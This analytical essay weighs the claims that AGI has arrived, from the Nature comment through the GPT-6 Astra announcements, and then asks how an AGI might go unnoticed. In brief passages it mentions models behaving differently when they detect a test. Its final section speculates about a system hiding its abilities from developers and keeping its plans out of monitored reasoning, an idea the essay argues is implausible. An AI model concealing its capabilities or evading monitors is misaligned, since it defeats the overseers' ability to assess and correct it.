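Most people who say AGI has arrived accept that current models have serious weaknesses, but argue that a system can be generally intelligent despite them, as people are. The most careful version of this argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and the least careful versions appeared in the announcements that followed GPT-6 Astra's release that September.

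### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who wrote the *Nature* comment, work at the University of California San Diego in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They have no obvious financial stake in the answer. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means breadth, or ability in many different fields, together with depth, or strong performance within them.
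3. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.
4. The best language models converse and solve problems well in many fields.

Therefore the best language models have general intelligence.

In the university's own account of the comment, Erika Johnson explains that Chen and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability for AGI. They also distrust the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost everything a human can. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their worry as "which human?" If that human is an imaginary person who combines the skills of every expert, no real person meets the definition.

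Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three levels of performance. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Alan Turing proposed a test for this in 1950, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. In such a test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the highest because hardly any human reaches it.

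### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues also answer standard objections. Philosophers disputed several of these answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Philosophers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too | Models make different mistakes, which are harder to predict |
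| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative |
| Models set no goals of their own | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | The huge difference suggests that children learn in another way |

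The answer about chess works only if intelligence means skill. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition the master who needed one year is more intelligent, even though the two play equally well.

The answer about false statements is also too hasty. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a model may answer a question perfectly but fail when someone rewords it. It is doubtful that such a model has the depth Chen and colleagues require.

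Daniel Story, another commenter, pointed out that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of AGI, which refers to what humans can do, but later say that requiring a body is biased towards humans. If human abilities set the standard, controlling a body should count, because humans can do it. Chen and colleagues can avoid this inconsistency by relying only on breadth and depth, but then they prove less, because a system could be generally intelligent in that sense without matching humans across the range of cognitive tasks.

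*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the comment, objects to the same shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" brings to mind superintelligence and science-fiction robots, and the comment's argument establishes neither. Human-level intelligence also consists of many different abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

### Whether good answers show intelligence

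The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to anything a person might type. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because the example still shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent.

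Giving good answers is different from being intelligent, but good answers can still be strong evidence of intelligence. No real machine can store every answer in advance, so one that can handle questions nobody anticipated must be working something out. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

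Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more persuasive. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Developers train language models on human writing, so humanlike conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, but it has less force against a correct solution to a new mathematical problem, because a proof is real if every step is valid, even if a model produced it by imitation.

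*Nature* also published replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain the behaviour of language models without appealing to intelligence, but cannot explain human behaviour that way. Engineers built the models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism accounts for the models' behaviour. He would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

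This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would not stop being intelligent. Someone can also know how engineers trained a model without knowing how it solves a particular problem. Bergen says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote another reply for *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, so high scores may not carry over to ordinary life. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

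Their best evidence comes from comparing how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. Unlike Maudlin's table, this difference matters in use, because someone who relies on a rating needs to know when it might be wrong.

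Another part of their reply soon became outdated. In early 2026 they said that models struggled with long tasks, but by November METR had measured a time horizon of 27 hours. Their criticism that models depended on people to set tasks and to check and correct the results has held up better, since the best models still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

Philosophers commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) also disagreed about whether models can go beyond their training data. One thought that models only interpolate, that is, fill gaps between examples they have seen, but that people mostly do this too, even in science. Another replied that interpolation is hard to apply to language models, because their inputs can vary in so many ways that almost any new input falls outside the range of the examples.

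### Arguments from generality alone

Chen and colleagues could cite expert-level results. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing in 2023, when the best chatbots still made simple arithmetic mistakes, so *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had to rely mainly on the models' range. It listed five kinds of generality: the models could deal with almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, use dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained to do.

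They thought the ability to follow new instructions was especially important. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, and ask a model to find some. Earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned. Deep Blue, for instance, could only play chess.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, completed in 1945, which was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is helpful but assumes too much. ENIAC's successors mostly did the same kind of thing faster and with more memory, but it was far from clear in 2023 that a faster chatbot with more memory could do every kind of cognitive work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to tasks that people can state and answer in words and that can be scored, which leaves out much of what people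 do, such as bringing up a child.

Critics such as Vannacci say that a system must work in a particular way to count as AGI, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a useful answer. They say that a good enough test should settle the matter, and that if a test is not good enough, people should improve it. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which sells AI models, but this argument does not depend on trusting him.

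In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) makes the simplest case that AGI has already arrived. He says that the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general", and he dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could do many language tasks better than models trained for each one. He is sure that if those researchers had seen the models of 2026 back then, they would have called them AGI.

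Sloan admits that the models lack access to most of the physical world and still fail at many tasks. But he thinks that anyone who has to distinguish between kinds of generality is already dealing with AGI. This makes "AGI" a term for the range of tasks a system can attempt, regardless of how well it does them. The usual definitions also require a system to match people, and GPT-3 plainly did not. Sloan complains that those definitions rely on disputed words such as "human" and "work", but "general" is disputed too.

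Sloan says his declaration is strategic as well as sincere. He suspects that AI companies benefit from a goal that keeps receding, because they can always ask for more money to reach it. If everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, the companies would have to answer for what their products do now.

### The argument from agents

*2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". On this account, a system needs knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until it finds an answer. Models gained the knowledge through training and the ability to reason by spending longer on a problem. Coding agents added persistence in the weeks before the essay appeared in January 2026.

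The essay describes a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to promote software to engineers. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have an active following, rules out two finalists because they are unlikely to move, and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes. The agent changes its approach several times without help, which a fixed program could not do. But the story ends before anyone learns whether the candidate was interested or would have been good at the job.

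The economist Basil Halperin described a less impressive experience in Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His anecdote does not refute the earlier one, but together they show that the argument from agents depends on how often a person has to step in. Sequoia gives no figure for that.

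Sequoia acknowledges that agents still lose track of their tasks and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. It also says that its writers are investors and that their definition is imprecise. They want founders to build companies around agents, which gives them a reason to be enthusiastic. But the growth in time horizons since January supports much of what they said about the trend.

### What Brockman and Huang said

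OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026) reports that he singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer as an important advance.

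Brockman was vaguer about what AGI meant. M.G. Siegler, quoting The New Stack, reports that when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term had once mattered legally because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause that depended on it, but it no longer did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had not happened.

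Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang, like Brockman, therefore had an obvious reason to celebrate, though that doesn't make his claim wrong. More importantly, neither man gave an argument that anyone could check. The AGI Society found that neither had named a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

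The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but that description doesn't set a threshold. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, and at what. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is equally a problem for anyone who says Astra is not AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

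Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Looking for such failures is close to the search for weak points that Shane Legg proposes for minimal AGI. Legg and Demis Hassabis both still placed AGI in the future after Astra's release. They work for Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and might not want to concede that OpenAI got there first, but they have not said that Google has reached AGI either.

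Halperin would look for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected AI to add one percentage point to economic growth, he reasons, interest rates after inflation should rise by about one point. Growth of 10 per cent would push them to around 10 per cent, and nothing like that has happened. He also cites two MIT economists' finding that long-term American government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth. But a system could match a person and still take years to spread through the economy, so it isn't evidence about whether Astra can match one.

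### Who is moving the threshold

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. The complaint against sceptics is older than Astra, and an April 2024 blog post summed it up in its title, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*. The clearest example is the Turing test, which many people treated for decades as a serious standard for machine intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, few sceptics changed their minds.

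People had reason to distrust the Turing test before modern language models passed it. Marcus and his colleagues point out that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had reportedly passed a version of it by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Steven Pinker argues more generally that scientists should not keep one benchmark for ever, because they need better tests as they learn more. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly agree. They say that a person who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, but a model trained for the exam may not be able to.

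It is fair to replace a test after showing that a system can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure, but not just because a machine has passed. By this standard, the sceptics' treatment of mathematics is questionable. In early 2026, Marcus and his colleagues played down AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure and had attracted little effort. In September, OpenAI reported that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is neither obscure nor neglected. If the proof is right, sceptics can still say that mathematics is only one field, but they can no longer say that AI solves only neglected problems.

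Marcus answered Huang within hours, saying that the post offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses him of then switching from the definition based on a well-educated adult, which he helped to develop, to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like superintelligence. Some of the tasks are far beyond ordinary adults, but Marcus and Brundage published them in December 2024, ten months before the other definition and nearly two years before Astra. Marcus chose the harder of two existing standards and did not invent a new one to exclude Astra. His bet and his public reputation as a critic do give him an interest in denying that AGI has arrived.

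The evidence against promoters is at least as good. In March 2026 Huang said that AGI had arrived and defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. In September he announced its arrival again without mentioning that definition, which nobody had shown Astra could meet. The definition in OpenAI's charter is far more demanding than Brockman's "spiritual concept". Sequoia's definition has no threshold, so almost any persistent and fairly capable agent could meet it.

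Marcus and his colleagues say that the meaning of AGI was broadly stable until people with commercial motives weakened it, partly by defining it in terms of economically useful work. The history does not support this. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about work that AI could take over from people, and some later definitions based on work are very strict.

Commercial interests can favour a high threshold for AGI as well as a low one. A company selling a model may want to say that AGI has arrived, while one raising money may prefer to say that it is close. Sloan accuses the industry of keeping the threshold out of reach, and Marcus accuses it of lowering the threshold to fit its products. Both can be right about different companies, or about the same company in different years.

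### Disagreements about facts and about words

We can sort these disputes by asking whether two people would still disagree if they accepted all the same test results. Sloan and Walsh probably would. Sloan accepts that the models fail at many tasks, and Walsh accepts that they do some things very well, but they disagree about whether a system with such gaps counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Legg disagree in much the same way, although both work for Google and know its models well.

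Sequoia and Halperin disagree at least partly about facts, because someone could count how often agents need help. The main disputes divide roughly like this:

| Question | What is in dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike those in their training data? | Facts | New problems that nobody has published |
| How much supervision do agents need? | Facts | Records of how often people step in during real work |
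| Does Astra fail at things that children can do? | Facts | A long search by people who want to find failures |
| Is a wide range enough, or must a system match people at most tasks? | Words | A stated definition |
| Does AGI need a body, or goals of its own? | Mostly words | A stated definition |
| Can behaviour alone show intelligence? | Philosophy | Better arguments about what intelligence is |

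The philosophical question matters less for some purposes. Maudlin believes that an unintelligent machine could, in principle, give every answer an intelligent one would. Whether or not he is right, an employer choosing between that machine and a worker would face the same decision, and so would a government worried about what the machine might do.

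## How AGI could exist without being noticed

An AGI could go unnoticed because people use it without realising how capable it is, because its owner keeps it secret, or because it consists of many systems that nobody has tested together. Employers and governments could not respond to an AGI they did not know about.

### Public models with undiscovered abilities

In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Shehu expects people to recognise AGI only in retrospect. Shehu is the chief AI officer of a large public university, where software that began by helping staff has started to recommend, sort and schedule their work. Similarly, email software first filtered spam, then ranked messages, then suggested replies, and can now handle whole exchanges. Shehu sees no single moment when email stopped being just a tool.

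This describes people's reliance on AI better than it describes AI's ability. A spam filter makes billions of decisions that nobody checks, but it is nowhere near AGI. People might also hand very few decisions to a system far more capable than they realised.

AI ability also rises without any visible threshold. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If reasonable people disagree by up to 28 points about where human level is, the best models will take about two years to cross that range at that rate, and no single release will settle when AGI arrived.

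What a model can do depends on its instructions and on the software around it, so people sometimes discover an ability months after a model's release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's public models a set of arithmetic problems, and it solved 17.7 per cent of them. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7 per cent. More recently, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 once software preserved its reasoning.

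Some people think current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and need only the right scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools, notes and instructions. Todd replies that some of the models' gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the scaffolding, AGI does not exist yet. His second point is right about a model that would need years of further engineering, but it is less convincing when the model needs only one more sentence of instructions, as in Kojima's experiment, because anyone could have used the ability immediately.

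Researchers can look for undiscovered abilities by testing old models with new software. If a model did not meet a definition of AGI at its release but met it a year later with new software and no further training, an AGI had been in public use for a year without anyone knowing. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, which makes their scores less reliable.

Of the definitions compared earlier, DeepMind's Competent AGI is the easiest for a public model to have met unnoticed, because it concerns most cognitive tasks and no standard test covers that whole range. A model is much less likely to have met OpenAI's charter definition unnoticed, because employers would have found that they could give the model most of their work.

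### Stronger models inside the laboratories

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September also came from an internal model. In October, an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, according to Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of the two researchers who simplified and strengthened the proof. GeekRadar reported that, in papers dated 4 December, another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology.

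These results show extraordinary ability in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. They don't show whether the models could run a project for months or learn a new job, and outsiders cannot test the models to find out. On 5 December, after first telling the American government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This announcement revealed even less than the earlier results, because the companies did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. The public can therefore know that a powerful system exists without knowing much about what it can do.

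Past releases give a rough idea of how far internal models are usually ahead of public ones. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained its Sonnet model nine to 12 months earlier, which implies a gap of two to nine months, depending on which of two versions he meant. OpenAI's result on the Erdős conjecture came about four months before Astra's release, although the model that produced it may not be closely related to Astra. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the usual gap, with a wide margin of error. The company spends part of that time finishing and testing the model, so it may not have the model's full benefit for all six months.

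METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, an unreleased model six months ahead of the public frontier would have a horizon 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long, or about 86 hours instead of 27. It would still fail half of the tasks that take a person about two working weeks, so it could not do most paid work with little supervision. An ordinary release delay could therefore hide an AGI only if public models were already close to AGI. But if AI research sped up and horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the same delay would hide a model with a horizon about ten times the public frontier's.

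Companies may also decide never to release some models. One researcher in the interview study expects them to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that have learned from its answers, a technique called distillation. The large model would cost too much to run for customers, and if it were released, rivals could use distillation to copy it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that a company has a strong reason to guard a model that speeds up its own research. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release.

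### What OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI

Whether a company announces AGI can depend on its contracts. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under its published policy, which Fortune (2024) quotes, OpenAI's board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, cut off its largest investor from its most valuable technology by declaring AGI.

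Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the later changes to the clause. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is a poor test of intelligence because a very profitable narrow product could pass it, while an AGI that several competing companies sold at cost might not.

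In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. According to Microsoft (2025), it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if that happened. But it would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods once the panel verified AGI. Those methods included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so one fewer outside company would have been entitled to see them.

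Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could be trusted to decide alone whether AGI had arrived, because each had a large sum at stake. If OpenAI had owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, for example, declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense.

This incentive has largely disappeared. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording the same way. They are very probably right about the payments. But the announcement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's research rights, and the full contract is not public, so a smaller AGI provision might survive.

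Amazon's investment in OpenAI raised a similar suspicion. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion might depend on an AGI milestone or an IPO. GeekWire found that the final agreement included a secret milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," but that doesn't quite answer the suspicion, which was about a payment that AGI would trigger. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reports that Amazon disclosed on 31 July that it had paid the full amount, so Brockman's remarks about AGI in September could not have released the money.

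Companies still have commercial reasons to announce AGI, but Sanders and Casar's bill may soon give them a legal reason to deny it. If the bill became law, a company that said its model matched humans across a broad range of tasks would be admitting that the model was illegal.

### How long a secret could last

The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to reveal it. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden AGI has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The secret then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year if 20 people know it, but only an 8 per cent chance if 500 do.

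Real leaks are less random than this, because fear or loyalty can keep a whole organisation quiet. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for many years, but it could imprison people who talked, while an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor. The researchers in the interview study also mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting as reasons to doubt that companies could keep their progress secret.

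Keeping a model secret is also expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A company that held back its best model for a year might lose most of those sales. It would accept that loss only if using the model internally were worth more.

Competitors would also make the secret less valuable over time. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If internal models are six months ahead of released ones, anyone could download a model comparable to a company's internal one about ten months after the company first had it. The company might still be hiding its own system by then, but others would have similar abilities.

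A company's computing use would reveal less about a hidden AGI than its staff or competitors would. Outsiders can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research as for customers. A company with a similar budget could run a secret model for its own researchers without using an unusual amount of electricity.

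Governments generally require little disclosure of how AI companies use their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts these companies with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial plans before testing begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but an official who read one might learn that a model was dangerous without learning whether it matched humans. In the European Union, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, according to The Next Web.

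A private company could probably hide an AGI for several months, and perhaps for a year or two if very few people knew. Hiding one for a decade would take something closer to a military programme. But even several months could matter a great deal if the system was improving its successors. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see an intelligence explosion while the public uses models that are months behind, and warns that such a gap would concentrate power and leave society less time to react.

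### AGI spread across many systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how AGI could emerge without anyone knowing, as a "patchwork" AGI. This is a network of AI agents that can together perform all the tasks humans routinely perform, although no single agent could perform them all.

In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent plans the work and assigns a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could do so alone.

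Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect businesses to build such networks to save money. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so a business will often prefer cheap specialized agents and a program that sends each task to the right one. Shared protocols already let agents communicate and use each other's tools. A network might become an AGI gradually, as it gained skills, or suddenly, when someone introduced a better coordinating agent, and in either case there might be no new model to test.

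This would work better if the agents had different weaknesses. Suppose each agent can do 60 per cent of cognitive tasks. If their weaknesses are unrelated, five agents can together do about 99 per cent (1 − 0.4⁵). If all five run on the same model and share its weaknesses, they can still do only 60 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other, but copies are also less likely to make up for each other's weaknesses. If the models cannot retain what they learn from experience, the network would still need some other way to learn.

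Errors can accumulate too. If each of the four agents working on the financial report has a 90 per cent chance of doing its part correctly, the whole report will be correct only about 66 per cent of the time, unless the agents catch each other's mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI in a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was persistent and well coordinated, but in only one kind of work. Tomašev and colleagues present the patchwork as a future possibility and do not argue that today's agents have formed one.

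People might supply some of the skills a network lacks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as an AGI, in a weaker sense, if it used people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work while setting its own objectives and coordinating everything itself. If the network didn't have to set objectives and coordinate the work, almost any office with computers would qualify.

### Corporations and markets

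If a group of limited agents can be an AGI, AGI may be centuries old. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. Tomašev and colleagues also compare networks of agents to corporations, which can have aims that differ from their members' and solve problems no member could solve alone.

A large corporation does well by many definitions of general intelligence. It can design a car, fight a lawsuit and run a canteen. It also keeps records for decades and sometimes learns from its mistakes. But it isn't artificial in the relevant sense, because people do most of its thinking.

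A market is a weaker candidate because nobody can give it an arbitrary task. Someone who needs a legal brief can use the market to find a lawyer, but the lawyer has to write the brief. The price of copper does, however, reflect what millions of people know about supply and demand, which no single planner could find out.

Corporations show how AGI could arrive without an identifiable date. A company might replace its employees with AI agents one job at a time. It would start as a human organisation that used software and end as an artificial one, but no single replacement would have turned it from one into the other.

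### Jobs and productivity

An AGI that did most of the world's work would show up in economic statistics, whoever owned it. If AI took over half of all work within five years, total output stayed the same and the displaced workers found no other jobs, output per worker would double, growing by about 15 per cent a year. Todd notes that the economy kept growing at a steady 2 per cent a year through electricity, computers and the internet, and expects true AGI to break that pattern. No large economy is growing at close to 15 per cent.

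Employment has changed much less. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November 2026, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs, and the study names AI as a possible cause.

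Even if AI caused all of it, the shortfall is only about 1 per cent of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. The timing also suggests other causes, because the decline began within weeks of GPT-4's release, when AI could do hardly any office job unaided. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring after the pandemic may explain why the decline began, but they explain less well why it has lasted more than three years, so AI may well have contributed to the later part.

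Weak economic effects do not prove that AGI is absent, because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls before it rises. For example, a company might take 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work to reorganise the business around AI. If AI makes the other 90 employees 8 per cent more productive, the company's output still falls by about 3 per cent. After the reorganisation, all 100 might produce 30 per cent more than before.

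This excuse weakens with time. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that a public model is already an AGI. If an AGI had an 80 per cent chance of leaving no clear economic trace in its first year, a year without a clear trace should lower that estimate only to about 17 per cent. If it had a 10 per cent chance of leaving no clear trace over five years, five years without one should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. Astra had been public for only three months by December 2026, so the statistics could not yet show much about it.

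The economic evidence counts most against a patchwork AGI, which would exist only through agents doing large amounts of work for one another and for customers. It counts least against a secret AGI, because a company could use it for research alone, and its effects would appear in the company's discoveries long before they reached national statistics. An AGI that cost more to run than a human worker would also have little effect on employment.

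It is unclear why models with such high test scores have had such small economic effects. They may lack abilities that most jobs need, or businesses may be slow to use the abilities they have. New companies could help settle this, because they have no old procedures to reorganise. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, companies built around AI agents should soon outperform established ones while employing far fewer people. If they need almost as many people, the models probably lack important abilities.

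### A system that hides from its own developers

The most extreme idea is that an AGI already exists and hides from everyone, including the company that trained it. This is speculation. The system would have to conceal its best abilities throughout training, even though training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It would have to keep its plans out of the written reasoning that people and monitoring software read. To do anything beyond its assigned work, it would also have to use computing power without anyone noticing.

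Every copy of the system would also have to keep up the pretence. If people had a billion conversations with it each day and it gave itself away in one out of every hundred million, someone would have ten chances a day to notice. If believers answer that a sufficiently clever system would never slip, then no observation could count against their claim that a hidden AGI exists, and people could have made the same claim about the computers of 1990.
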